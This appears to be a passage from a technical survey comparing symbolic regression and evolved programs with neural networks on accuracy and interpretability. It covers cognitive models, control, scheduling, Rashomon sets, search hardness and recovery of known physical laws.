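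Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch to write cognitive models as programs. The programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best handcrafted model for each species. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a related study of rats by much of the same team, also compared programs with a simple neural network. The programs again beat the handcrafted model, but the network significantly outperformed them.

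AlphaEvolve largely closed that gap. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five datasets and compared the best programs with recurrent networks. Half the subjects in each dataset were held out from the search for testing. The score is the typical probability that a model assigned to the choice the subject made. The table shows the program's score minus the network's.

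| Subjects and task | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Monkeys choosing among three images | +1.0 |
| Rats in a task with an intermediate step | +0.17 |
| Flies choosing between two odours | +0.14 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | Not significant |
| Humans choosing among four keys | −0.9 |

On average, the programs and the neural networks performed equally well. The programs' largest win, on the monkey data, is weak evidence that they are better, because the network there did worse than even the handcrafted model, probably because it had too little data. On the human dataset, the network was clearly better.

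The programs in this table were long and repetitive. Kasenberg and colleagues estimated how hard they were to understand using Halstead effort, which is calculated from the number of operators, variables and constants. The best-fitting programs scored about 13 times as high as the handcrafted models and had 2.7 times as many lines.

A second search looked for simpler versions and rejected any program that scored below a minimum. The team set this minimum at 50%, 75% or 90% of the way from the handcrafted model's score to the best program's score. On average, the 90% versions had 30% of the original effort and the 50% versions had 10%, which made the 50% versions simpler than the handcrafted models. Nearly all the evolved programs still predicted better than the handcrafted models.

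Simplifying the programs worsened their fit. On the human dataset, the best-fitting programs beat the handcrafted model by an average of 5.8 percentage points. A program that kept only half of that gain would lose 2.9 points, about three times the 0.9-point gap between the long programs and the network. Most of the loss in this case would therefore come from shortening the program rather than from writing the model as a program.

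Short programs did better on rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), 411 people and four language models played games of 300 rounds against simple bots. AlphaEvolve then wrote programs to predict each player's next move, with a separate search for each type of player. Predictions about a perfectly random player would be right only a third of the time, but humans and language models both have habits that make them easier to predict.

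The programs matched a recurrent network at predicting humans and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and beat the network at predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1. Wang and colleagues had tuned the network extensively and took the best of three attempts for every method. They suspect that the network overfitted, whereas the search scored each program on games not used to fit its constants.

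Many of the shorter programs on the Pareto front scored almost as well as the best, so Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program within half a percentage point of the top score for each type of player. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a table of how often the opponent plays each move after each of its own previous moves, and the program for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. These differences may explain why the stronger language models won more often than people did, but a program can predict a player's behaviour well without describing how the player decides.

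A long program is not always easier to study than the network it replaces, because the network can be small. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that networks with one to four units often predict choices better than classical cognitive models. Researchers can plot the whole state of a network that small on a graph.

### Landing a simulated spacecraft

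In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action. The policy is usually a neural network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, limits how much each update changes the policy.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural network trained with PPO to evolved Python code on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The policy receives eight numbers, such as height, speed and angle, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The language model GPT-4o wrote the code, guided by statistics about each attempt and descriptions of how it failed. Both methods used about a million simulation steps.

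| Policy | Size | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | About 10,000 weights | 214 | 60% |
| Best evolved program | 59 lines | 144 | 70% |

A landing counted as successful if it earned at least 200 points. The program succeeded more often but had a much lower average, so its failures must have been worse. If successful landings averaged 250 points for both policies, the network's failures would average about 160, close to a success, and the program's would average about −105, which suggests crashes. Guo and colleagues recommend the program for safety-critical uses because engineers can inspect it. That is an advantage, but an operator who wants to avoid crashes might still prefer the network.

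The program's higher success rate is also weak evidence. During the search, Guo and colleagues tested each program on ten landings. If they also used ten for the final comparison, the difference between 70% and 60% is a single landing. They report no spread for the best program, and they ran PPO with its default settings. In another experiment, with about 45 calls to the language model instead of 200, the search method that produced the program averaged only 40% successful landings over five runs, and FunSearch averaged 22%.

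The code is easy to follow. It divides the descent into three phases by height and applies a few thresholds in each. Near the ground, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.2 units. An engineer can change that number directly, whereas changing one weight in the network would have no obvious meaning.

### Rules for training other networks

PPO is a training rule that people wrote. Researchers have also tried to find rules that produce better agents through automated search. The learned rule can be a network, a formula or code, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares all three.

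They first trained networks to act as parts of the training process. They then used PySR to find formulas that imitate each network's output. From each Pareto front, they chose the most accurate formula because it trained better agents than the one PySR picks by default. To get code, they gave the language model o3-mini a handwritten rule and the scores of earlier attempts, and asked it for improvements. They tested each rule on the tasks used to develop it and on new ones.

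| What the rule does | Inputs | Formula | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits how far each update changes the policy | 7 | About as good as the network | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| Updates the agent's weights, with basic information | 8 | Poor | Clearly the best |
| Updates the agent's weights, with extra information about training | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| Same, with memory | 20 | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
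| Replaces the whole policy update, with memory | 19 | Not tried | Not tried |

The formula did well on the first rule, whose seven inputs are all built from two quantities. With 20 inputs, PySR produced simple formulas that were almost constant. The language model could not use the extra inputs properly even though the prompt explained them, and many of its programs crashed.

PySR could not imitate the network that used 20 inputs, even though that network had only about 1,000 weights, so size alone does not explain the failure. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt a formula for the rules with memory. A formula has no memory of its own, so it would need the inputs from each of the last 20 steps as separate variables, more than 380 in all.

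The code in the fourth row succeeded largely because it used few of its inputs. It was very close to Adam, the standard handwritten optimiser the search had started from, and later versions that used more of the inputs did much worse. The code also had an advantage over the networks because Goldie and colleagues tuned its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for every task. They could not try code for the last rule because the search had no suitable starting point.

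Goldie and colleagues developed each rule only once because of the expense, so small differences could be due to luck, but the failures with 20 inputs were probably too large for that. They conclude that networks are the only practical option for learned rules with many inputs.

The strongest learned rule so far, described in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025), is also a network. It takes in an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The team developed it by training many agents on 57 Atari games and adjusting the rule so that the agents scored higher. It outperformed the existing rules, all designed by people, on those games and on another set of games it had never been used on.

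Those existing rules were readable equations, so a network outperformed the best that people had written. Oh and colleagues did not run a program search on the same games, and such a search might find equally good code. They had to run experiments on their own rule to learn what it was doing, much as with any other black-box model.

### Scheduling jobs in data centres

Google has used a scheduling rule evolved by AlphaEvolve across all its data centres. When a new job arrives, the scheduler must choose a machine with enough free processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, it can take no more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other is wasted. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and tested new versions in a simulator built from records of past jobs.

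Novikov and colleagues print the rule in full. If the job would take up a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. The table shows how this works for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
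| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The first two terms favour machines with more room. The last two are smallest when c and m are equal, so they favour machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. On the third machine, one more job of the same kind would use up the cores and leave 48 GB of memory that no job could use.

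After Google introduced the one-line rule, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, or about one machine in every 140.

Novikov and colleagues write that they chose the code over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no score for the alternative, so the size of the code's advantage is unknown. The code was also fairly safe to introduce, because it only ranks machines that the scheduling system has already found capable of running the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

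For many problems in computer systems, the existing solution is code and there is no network to compare with. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) used OpenEvolve on several of these problems. One involved large language models made of many specialised parts, called experts, spread over several processors. Some experts get more work than others, so a program must regularly rearrange them to even out the load. The evolved program balanced the load as well as the best human-written version in the comparison and ran about five times as fast. This is good evidence that program search can improve on code written by skilled programmers, but it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using readable code instead of a network.

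### Which tasks have small and large losses

The losses were smallest on tasks with few inputs. The cosmological formulas need only a handful of numbers, and the scheduling rule needs two ratios. For cloud cover, Grundner and colleagues found that PySR used only five or six inputs and GP-GOMEA three or four, however many they supplied. The resulting equations missed anything the other inputs could have contributed. Code can handle more inputs than a formula if a language model can interpret them, as it probably could with the speed and angle of a spacecraft. But code failed with the 20 technical measurements in Goldie and colleagues' study.

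A good starting point also helps. The searches that started from Halofit, Adam and Google's earlier scheduling rule could return a good result even if they found few improvements, because each starting point already worked.

Tasks that require memory are a serious problem for equations but not necessarily for programs, because a program can store values from one step and use them in the next. The evolved cognitive models did this and predicted about as well as recurrent networks. On some datasets they needed long code to do so, and the shorter versions predicted less well.

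Networks usually gained more than equations did as the data grew, and they did worst with the small monkey dataset and with a single column of weather data. A readable model is most competitive when data is scarce. It is most likely to perform much worse than a network when data is plentiful and many inputs each contribute a little.

The cloud-cover study is the best evidence for the effect of inputs and data, because it varied both while keeping the task the same. The other patterns come from comparing very different tasks, often in studies whose authors were proposing the readable method. Several of the favourable features also tend to occur together. The matter power spectrum, for instance, has few inputs, little noise and a good existing formula, so we cannot tell from its success which of the three matters most.

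## When accuracy is lost, is the cause the readable form or the search?

An equation may predict less accurately than a neural network for three reasons. There may be no short equation that fits the data well. One may exist, but the search may never find it. Or the search may find it, but the program may return a shorter, less accurate one. Only the first problem comes from the readable form itself, and better software could remove the other two.

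Accuracy lost to a poor search is easy to blame on the readable form. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was really grading CART, his own program from 1984, which splits and prunes by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer programs can find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets.

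### Splitting the loss into three parts

The total loss is the R² of the best black-box model minus the R² of the equation the user receives, both measured on new data. It is the sum of three parts:

total loss = form loss + search loss + selection loss

The table works this out with invented numbers, for a program that allows up to 30 nodes.

| Model | R² on new data | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
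| Best black-box model | 0.90 | |
| Best possible equation of up to 30 nodes | 0.88 | 0.02 (form) |
| Best equation the search found | 0.85 | 0.03 (search) |
| Equation the program returned | 0.81 | 0.04 (selection) |

The total loss is 0.09, but only 0.02 of it comes from using a short equation (the form loss). Unlike the other two losses, the form loss can be negative, because an equation sometimes predicts better than any black-box model. The split also depends on the size limit. Raising the limit to 60 nodes might reduce the form loss, but the search would have far more equations to explore and might miss more of the good ones.

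Users can test every equation on the Pareto front on new data to estimate how much accuracy they lost by choosing the wrong one. Separating the loss caused by the readable form from the loss caused by the search is harder, because it requires knowing the best possible equation of a given size.

### Why a simple model may exist

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same dataset almost equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that when there are many such models, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

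They define the Rashomon set as every model whose training error is close to the lowest:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance the user chooses. If the best model misclassifies 10% of cases and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 15%.

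The most basic version of the argument treats simple models as a random sample of all models. If 1% of a very large collection belongs to the Rashomon set, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one member. If only 0.1% belongs, the sample must be about 4,600 for the same chance.

Simple models are not really a random sample, so the main theorem relies on three conditions instead:

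1. Models that make similar predictions have similar errors.
2. For every model in the Rashomon set, some simple model makes nearly the same predictions.
3. The set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models.

Suppose a complex model has an error of 0.12, and a simple model's predictions differ from the complex model's by at most 0.01. If the error changes by at most twice the change in the predictions, the simple model's error is at most 0.14. That is within the limit of 0.15, so the simple model is also in the set.

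Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that perform close to the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that complex models overfit noisy data, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction perform close to the best. For example, when Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, partly from electrical records that went back to the 1880s, boosting did no better than logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

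Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 classification datasets with five methods, ranging from logistic regression to random forests. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees. On the datasets with the largest sets, the accuracies of all five methods were within about 5 percentage points. But the methods sometimes had similar accuracies when the set was small, so similar accuracies don't prove that the set is large. Five points is also a loose standard, since programs and networks differed by only 0.9 points on the human players' choices in the previous section.

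### Do the conditions hold for equations and code?

The first condition holds for programs that predict choices. It usually holds for equations too, though it can fail where an equation divides by something close to zero. It fails for tasks that need an exact answer, such as AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication, where a scheme with slightly wrong weights is useless.

The second condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of inputs grows. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well simple functions approximate complex ones, including one for step functions, which predict a constant value in each of N regions. For a broad class of functions with d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes twice as many regions with one input, about a thousand times as many with ten, and about a million times as many with twenty. An equation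 can do better if the function has a convenient structure, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Rudin also counts additive models and optimised decision trees as simple models, so a dataset could have an accurate simple model without having an accurate short equation.

Some direct evidence suggests that equations have Rashomon sets too. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, report that when noise is almost strong enough to hide the true equation, many dissimilar equations fit about equally well. They say this is usual with real data. Having many such equations makes it more likely that a short one is accurate, but that equation may be the wrong explanation.

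Rudin accepts image recognition as an objection to the argument. She limits her claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two patients with identical records may fare differently. Large neural networks dominate tasks without this noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, and nobody has found a short formula or program that recognises objects as well as they do. An equation of 30 nodes has room for at most 15 variables, while even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. A short program does not face the same limit because it can loop over every pixel.

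The form loss is likely to be largest when the data has little noise and the process behind it has no simple law. Clean data can still have a short equation. For example, a five-node law perfectly fits the noiseless data for the imaginary planets in the first section.

### Why the search can miss a good equation

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that finding the best equation is at least as hard as unbounded subset sum. This is the problem of deciding whether given whole numbers, each used any number of times, can add up to a target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 but not to 29.

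Virgolin and Pissis turn this into symbolic regression by building a data table with a single row. Here the inputs would be 6, 10 and 15, and the output 31. They allow only addition, so every equation is a sum of inputs, possibly with repeats. An equation has zero error only if its sum equals 31, as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ does. A fast method that always found the best equation would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

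Virgolin and Pissis add a second row, in which every input and the output are zero, so that the proof still holds when constants are fitted. The constant 31 fits the first row perfectly, but the second row forces the constant to be zero.

The proof covers the worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical scientific data. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that the proof has a notable limitation. It also concludes that symbolic regression is NP-hard, but starts from a different problem. A program probably cannot find the best equation quickly for every dataset, but it could still find very good ones for most.

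A count of the possible equations shows the practical difficulty. With five operators, one variable and one kind of constant, the number of trees with n operators is

number of tree shapes × 5ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹

Three operators give 5 shapes and 5 × 125 × 16 = 10,000 trees.

| Nodes | Trees | Time to test them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | Less than a second |
| 7 | 10,000 | Less than a second |
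| 11 | 8.4 million | 8 seconds |
| 21 | 336 trillion | About 11 years |
| 29 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | About 17 million years |

More variables make the numbers grow faster still. With ten variables instead of one, the number of five-node trees rises from 400 to 66,550.

Many of these trees are equivalent. The 20 trees with three nodes reduce to eight different formulas once the constants are fitted. For example, D + c, c + D and D − c all describe the same lines. An exhaustive search can save much time by skipping duplicates, but an evolutionary search often fails to skip them. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) compared an evolutionary search with a full list of distinct formulas on two real datasets, on water flow in rough pipes and the motion of galaxies. The evolutionary search explored only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept testing equivalents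 of ones it had already tried.

### Comparing programs with the best possible equations

Exhaustive search is practical for short equations, and it makes the search loss measurable. In *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, Fong and Motani (2025) searched all expressions up to a fixed size on 34 SRBench datasets and published the best R² at every length for each dataset as a benchmark. A program's search loss is the best R² minus the program's R² at the same length. Their summary gives no overall figure for how far existing programs fall short.

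They also tried eight methods of fitting the constants, including BFGS, which PySR uses, and got very similar results. So when a program misses the best short equation on these datasets, it probably never tried the right form.

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) compares PySR with the best possible equations on measurements of how fast the universe has expanded. PySR matched the true Pareto front up to a complexity of 6 and improved little beyond that, although better equations existed. The test used one dataset and one configuration of an early version of PySR, so other settings might have done better. On a second dataset, which came from the bell curve, only the exhaustive search showed how simple an accurate formula could be. The textbook formula, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), can be written as 0.399 × 0.607^(x²).

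Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, found that a systematic search of small expressions was more accurate than leading programs on standard benchmarks. They reduced the number of candidates by storing repeated parts of an expression only once. For example, x⁴ + x³ needs five operators as a tree if powers are built by multiplying and squaring, but only three if it is rewritten as x²(x² + x) and x² is reused. The basic search still could not handle moderately large expressions, so they also searched for useful combinations of variables, such as x₁/x₂, and added these as new inputs.

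For longer equations, the best evidence that the search lost accuracy comes from comparing programs. If one program finds an equation that is both shorter and more accurate than another's, the readable form cannot be the cause of the second program's lower accuracy. DIGEST's equations were shorter on average than TPSR's and had a higher median R², so TPSR must have missed better equations on at least some of the datasets. In the 2021 benchmark, Operon outperformed XGBoost while ten other equation programs did worse than XGBoost, probably in large part because of search or selection.

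### When the program finds a good equation but returns another

Billa and colleagues suspect that PySR did worse on larger datasets because its selection rule favours short equations too strongly. The rule only considers equations whose squared error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front, which limits how much accuracy can be lost. If the most accurate equation has an R² of 0.90 on the training data, the returned one has at least 0.85, but if the most accurate one has 0.60, the returned one could have as little as 0.40.

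The rule also ignores the number of rows. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend choosing the equation with the shortest description length, which is approximately

(N/2) × ln(error) + (k/2) × ln N − ln(prior)

N is the number of rows, k is the number of fitted constants, the error is the mean squared error, and the prior is the probability given to the equation's form before seeing the data. Suppose a longer equation has one extra constant and a 1% lower error. With 100 rows, the lower error reduces the first term by 0.5 but the extra constant adds 2.3, so the shorter equation wins. With 10,000 rows, the reduction is 50 and the constant adds only 4.6, so the longer equation wins unless its form is far less plausible. PySR's score is the same with 100 rows as with 10,000.

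This supports the suspicion of Billa and colleagues, but the rule can also choose equations that are too long. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo ran PySR with its default settings on data from a straight line with added noise. It found the line when there was little noise, but when there was a lot, it returned needlessly complex equations even with 1,000 rows. On data that was just the number 31 plus noise, it returned a complex equation every time. A constant is the simplest possible equation, so its score is always 0.

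Researchers often override the rule. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) warns that choosing by score alone is likely to favour simpler equations that capture the main influences on star formation but miss finer influences. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), the researchers recorded both PySR's choice and the most accurate equation from each of 25 runs. They then required equations to behave sensibly across the whole range of the data, and preferred ones that appeared in several runs. When candidates were otherwise similar, they chose the one that looked most like a neural network's predictions.

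A better automatic rule may be possible. Soltani and Kronberger (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested several statistical criteria on seven synthetic datasets. On most of them, minimum description length selected the shortest equations and the ones with the lowest error on new data. But the candidates were altered versions of the true equations, so the test was tidier than choosing from a real Pareto front.

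### Which cause is most likely in each setting

Comparing several searches can help identify the cause. If they reach very different results, some are missing good candidates. If they all stop at the same value, the cause may be the set of candidates the researchers allowed. This happened with the uncertainty inequality, where results improved only after researchers widened the class of functions.

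| Setting | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy tables of modest size | Search | The best equation programs match boosted trees, but many others do not |
| Large tables | Selection, possibly also form | PySR's equations stay short, and a longer search hardly helps |
| Cloud cover | Form | There is little noise and plenty of data, and the network wins even with the same inputs |
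| Image recognition | Form | A short equation can use only a few of the pixels |
| Simplified models of human choices | Selection | Keeping half of the improvement costs more than the gap between the long programs and the network |

Testing the longer equations from PySR's front on new data would be an easy way to check the conclusion about large tables. If none of them predicts better, the selection rule did not cause the loss. The conclusion about cloud cover is also uncertain, because nobody has searched all equations of that size, and Grundner and colleagues kept only equations they could interpret. Some of the cloud-cover loss may come from the search or from that restriction.

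## When a true law exists, does the search find it?

The last three sections judged equations and programs mainly by performance, but legibility also depends on whether an equation has the right form. Readers take the parts of an equation as facts about the world, for example that temperature matters or that an effect levels off. If the equation fits the data but has the wrong form, some of those facts are false, and the good fit makes them easy to believe. A black-box model can be just as wrong, but readers don't interpret its weights as laws of nature.

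Researchers check for this by testing ground-truth recovery on data from known equations.

### The Feynman equations

Udrescu and Tegmark built the best-known test from 100 equations in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Their program, AI Feynman, found all 100, while Eureqa found 71. Of 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks, AI Feynman found 90% and Eureqa 15%. These results made the problem look almost solved for clean physics data, though Eureqa was the only rival tested, and because its software is closed, outsiders can't match its computing effort to that of other programs.

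In 2021, La Cava and colleagues ran a broader test with 14 programs and 130 known equations. Of the equations, 116 came from the Feynman collection and 14 described systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. They added random noise equal to 0, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the target's typical size, and stopped each run after a million candidates or eight hours. An equation counted as recovered if it differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. For example, 7 × D^1.5 would count as recovering Kepler's law, but 2 × D^1.49 would not.

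Without noise, the second version of AI Feynman recovered 53% of the Feynman equations, and GP-GOMEA came next with 27%. At the highest noise level, four programs did better than AI Feynman: DSR, gplearn, AFP and AFP_FE. The last two use published algorithms from the team that created Eureqa. On the 14 systems that change over time, AI Feynman had no significant advantage at any noise level.

The programs that predicted best on ordinary data were often poor at recovering known equations. FEAT came third on the prediction datasets but last of the 14 at recovery, probably because most of the true equations are not weighted sums like the ones it builds. Operon, which came first on prediction, often reached an almost perfect R² on the known equations but recovered few of them. MRGP produced near-perfect fits more often than any other program but ranked 12th for recovery. It breaks an evolved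 equation into all its parts and fits a weighted sum of them, which suits matching data better than finding the true equation.

### Realistic numbers and irrelevant columns

The Feynman data also doesn't resemble real physical measurements. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, point out that it treats the speed of light as a variable and draws its value at random between 1 and 5. Most other quantities have the same range, so different laws can produce identical problems. For example, friction is a coefficient times a force, and the force on a charge is the charge times the electric field, so both become the product of two random numbers between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the equations have at least one such duplicate.

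The tables also contain only the inputs that belong in the equation. Someone studying friction for the first time might record contact area and speed as well, and would have to discover that neither belongs in the equation.

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt 120 of the datasets with realistic values and fixed physical constants. They also made a second copy of each with one to three columns of random numbers added. The table shows how many of the 120 equations each of five programs fitted almost perfectly (R² above 0.999) and how many it recovered. E2E is a transformer trained in advance on random equations, and uDSR combines DSR with a similar transformer and an evolutionary search.

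| Program | Near-perfect fits | Recovered | Near-perfect fits with random columns | Recovered with random columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 57 | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| uDSR | 70 | 24 | 37 | 6 |
| DSR | 51 | 19 | 52 | 4 |
| AI Feynman | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| E2E | 22 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

AI Feynman recovered 11 equations from a collection that had once seemed nearly solved. PySR recovered the most, but only about a quarter of the equations. Roughly two-thirds of uDSR's near-perfect fits were the wrong equation.

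The random columns made this much worse. DSR fitted 52 datasets almost perfectly but recovered the true equation for only four. Nearly half of its near-perfect equations included a column of random numbers, which a reader would wrongly conclude affects the result. None of PySR's near-perfect equations included one, but PySR found far fewer near-perfect equations than it had without the random columns.

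Matsubara and colleagues also asked 23 researchers and doctoral students to rate, from 1 to 5, how close various equations were to the true ones. The ratings had almost no correlation with R² (0.005). They correlated more strongly with edit distance, the number of nodes one must add, delete or rename to turn one expression tree into the other. That correlation was −0.42, negative because a smaller distance means a closer match. The correlation with R² may be low partly because many of the equations probably fitted very well and so differed little in R².

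### Laws that scientists found from data

Cranmer tested PySR on EmpiricalBench, a set of nine formulas that scientists discovered from measurements. Four of the datasets are historical, including the distances and speeds of galaxies that Edwin Hubble published in 1929. The other five are simulated, with realistic ranges and noise. The programs had to fit the physical constants themselves, as the original scientists did.

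Six programs each had five runs on each of the nine formulas, with up to an hour on eight processor cores. PySR found seven of the formulas in every run. No program found the other two, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. Out of 45 runs each, PySR succeeded 35 times, DSR 22 and Operon 9. A transformer trained on billions of random equations never succeeded.

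These are PySR's best recovery results on historical laws, but Cranmer wrote the program and ran the test. He notes that he was more likely to run his own software in a stable setting, and 17 of DSR's 45 runs failed to produce a usable equation. He also inspected every equation on each Pareto front by eye and counted a success if the true one appeared anywhere. He did this to test the search separately from the choice of a final equation, but a scientist who doesn't know the law would still have to pick it out of the list.

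The 2025 edition of SRBench reused the nine datasets and added three more from astronomy and physics. Aldeia and colleagues ran the same 25 programs as on the prediction datasets. For every dataset they printed one equation, the one whose size and accuracy came closest to those of the accepted formula. Only one of the 12 was the actual law. The program ITEA found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the time they take to pulse:

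brightness = −0.94 × log P

This success may have been easier than it looks. The benchmark lists the equation at three nodes, which is possible only if log P was already a column in the table and ITEA just had to find a straight line.

Why did PySR succeed in 35 of 45 runs on much the same data, when 25 programs together produced one law? Part of the answer is that Aldeia and colleagues looked at a single equation per dataset. A true law elsewhere on a program's front would probably not have counted. They also standardised the data, which means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread. This makes many programs work better but complicates the laws. Kepler's k × D^1.5 has five nodes, and in standardised units it becomes

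A × (D + B)^1.5 − C

which has nine nodes and three constants that must all be right. The datasets are also tiny. Kepler's has six rows, one for each planet known in his time, and the benchmark held back a quarter of them for testing.

Two of the 12 datasets have no accepted law to find. One concerns Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, which EmpiricalBench includes among its nine laws. Bode's law shows that people can also find short formulas that fit well and turn out to be wrong. It gives almost the right distance for Uranus but puts Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the true figure is about 30.

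### What the substitute equations get wrong

In place of Kepler's law, the 2025 benchmark printed

P = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × D − 0.56) + 0.78

with an R² of 1.00. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. This equation has ten nodes, one more than the true law in the same units.

Because tanh never exceeds 1, the formula never gives a period more than 2.76 standard deviations above the average. If the benchmark scaled the data using all six planets, that limit is about 37 years. Saturn, the outermost planet in the data, orbits the Sun in 29 years, which is within the limit. Uranus and Neptune, discovered in 1781 and 1846, take longer to orbit than the formula allows.

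| Planet | True period | Kepler's law | Substitute equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 84 years | 84 years | About 37 years |
| Neptune | 165 years | 165 years | About 37 years |

A reader who trusted the equation would conclude that no planet, however distant, can take longer than 37 years to complete an orbit. This limit is clear from the equation's form, but the data don't support it.

The ideal gas law says that the pressure of a gas is proportional to the amount of gas and its temperature, and inversely proportional to its volume. Its substitute had an R² of 0.99:

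pressure = 0.69 × log n + 1.64 − 0.89 + 0.48 × e^(−V)

Here n is the amount of gas and V is the volume, both standardised. (The printed version probably lost a pair of brackets around n + 1.64, because a standardised n is often negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm.) The equation omits temperature. In the data, temperature ranged only from about 304 to 393 kelvin, which changes the pressure by at most 30%, while the amount of gas varied much more, so leaving temperature out reduced accuracy only slightly. If someone heated a sealed tank from 300 to 600 kelvin, the pressure would double, but the equation would predict no change.

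A unit check would normally rule out a formula that adds the logarithm of an amount to the exponential of a volume. Standardising the variables removes their units, so this check is no longer possible.

### When several equations fit equally well

A better search would not always solve the problem, because the data may be unable to distinguish the true equation from others. In everyday physics, velocities simply add up. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the combined velocity is

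(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For two velocities of 300 metres per second, the two rules differ by one part in a trillion. At half the speed of light each, simple addition gives c and Einstein's rule gives 0.8c. Matsubara and colleagues warn that data from a narrow range cannot separate the two theories. A search on such data would return simple addition, and every rule for preferring short equations would favour it.

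Collecting data where candidate equations disagree is a far more efficient way to tell them apart than collecting more where they nearly agree. *ERBench*, a 2026 benchmark described below, gives the purely mathematical example of x² and x² + log x, which are almost the same when x is large. At x = 100 they are 10,000 and about 10,004.6, a difference of 0.05%. If each measurement has an error of 1%, it takes about 470 measurements just to bring the error of the average down to the size of that difference. At x = 10 the difference is 2.3%, and a handful of measurements would be enough.

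A large Rashomon set helps in finding a simple, accurate model, but it makes explanation harder, because equations that all match the data may describe quite different mechanisms. The data supports only what those equations have in common. In both Kepler's law and its tanh substitute, the period rises with distance between Mercury and Saturn, so a reader can rely on that. The two equations differ on whether the rise ever stops, and data from six planets can't show which is right.

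A scientist therefore needs more than a good fit to claim that an equation explains the data. A correct prediction outside the original range is strong evidence, as Uranus's orbit would have been for Kepler's law. Theory can also help where it already exists. AI-Descartes uses an automated theorem prover to check whether a candidate equation follows from known principles and, if it does not, measures how far it is from being derivable.

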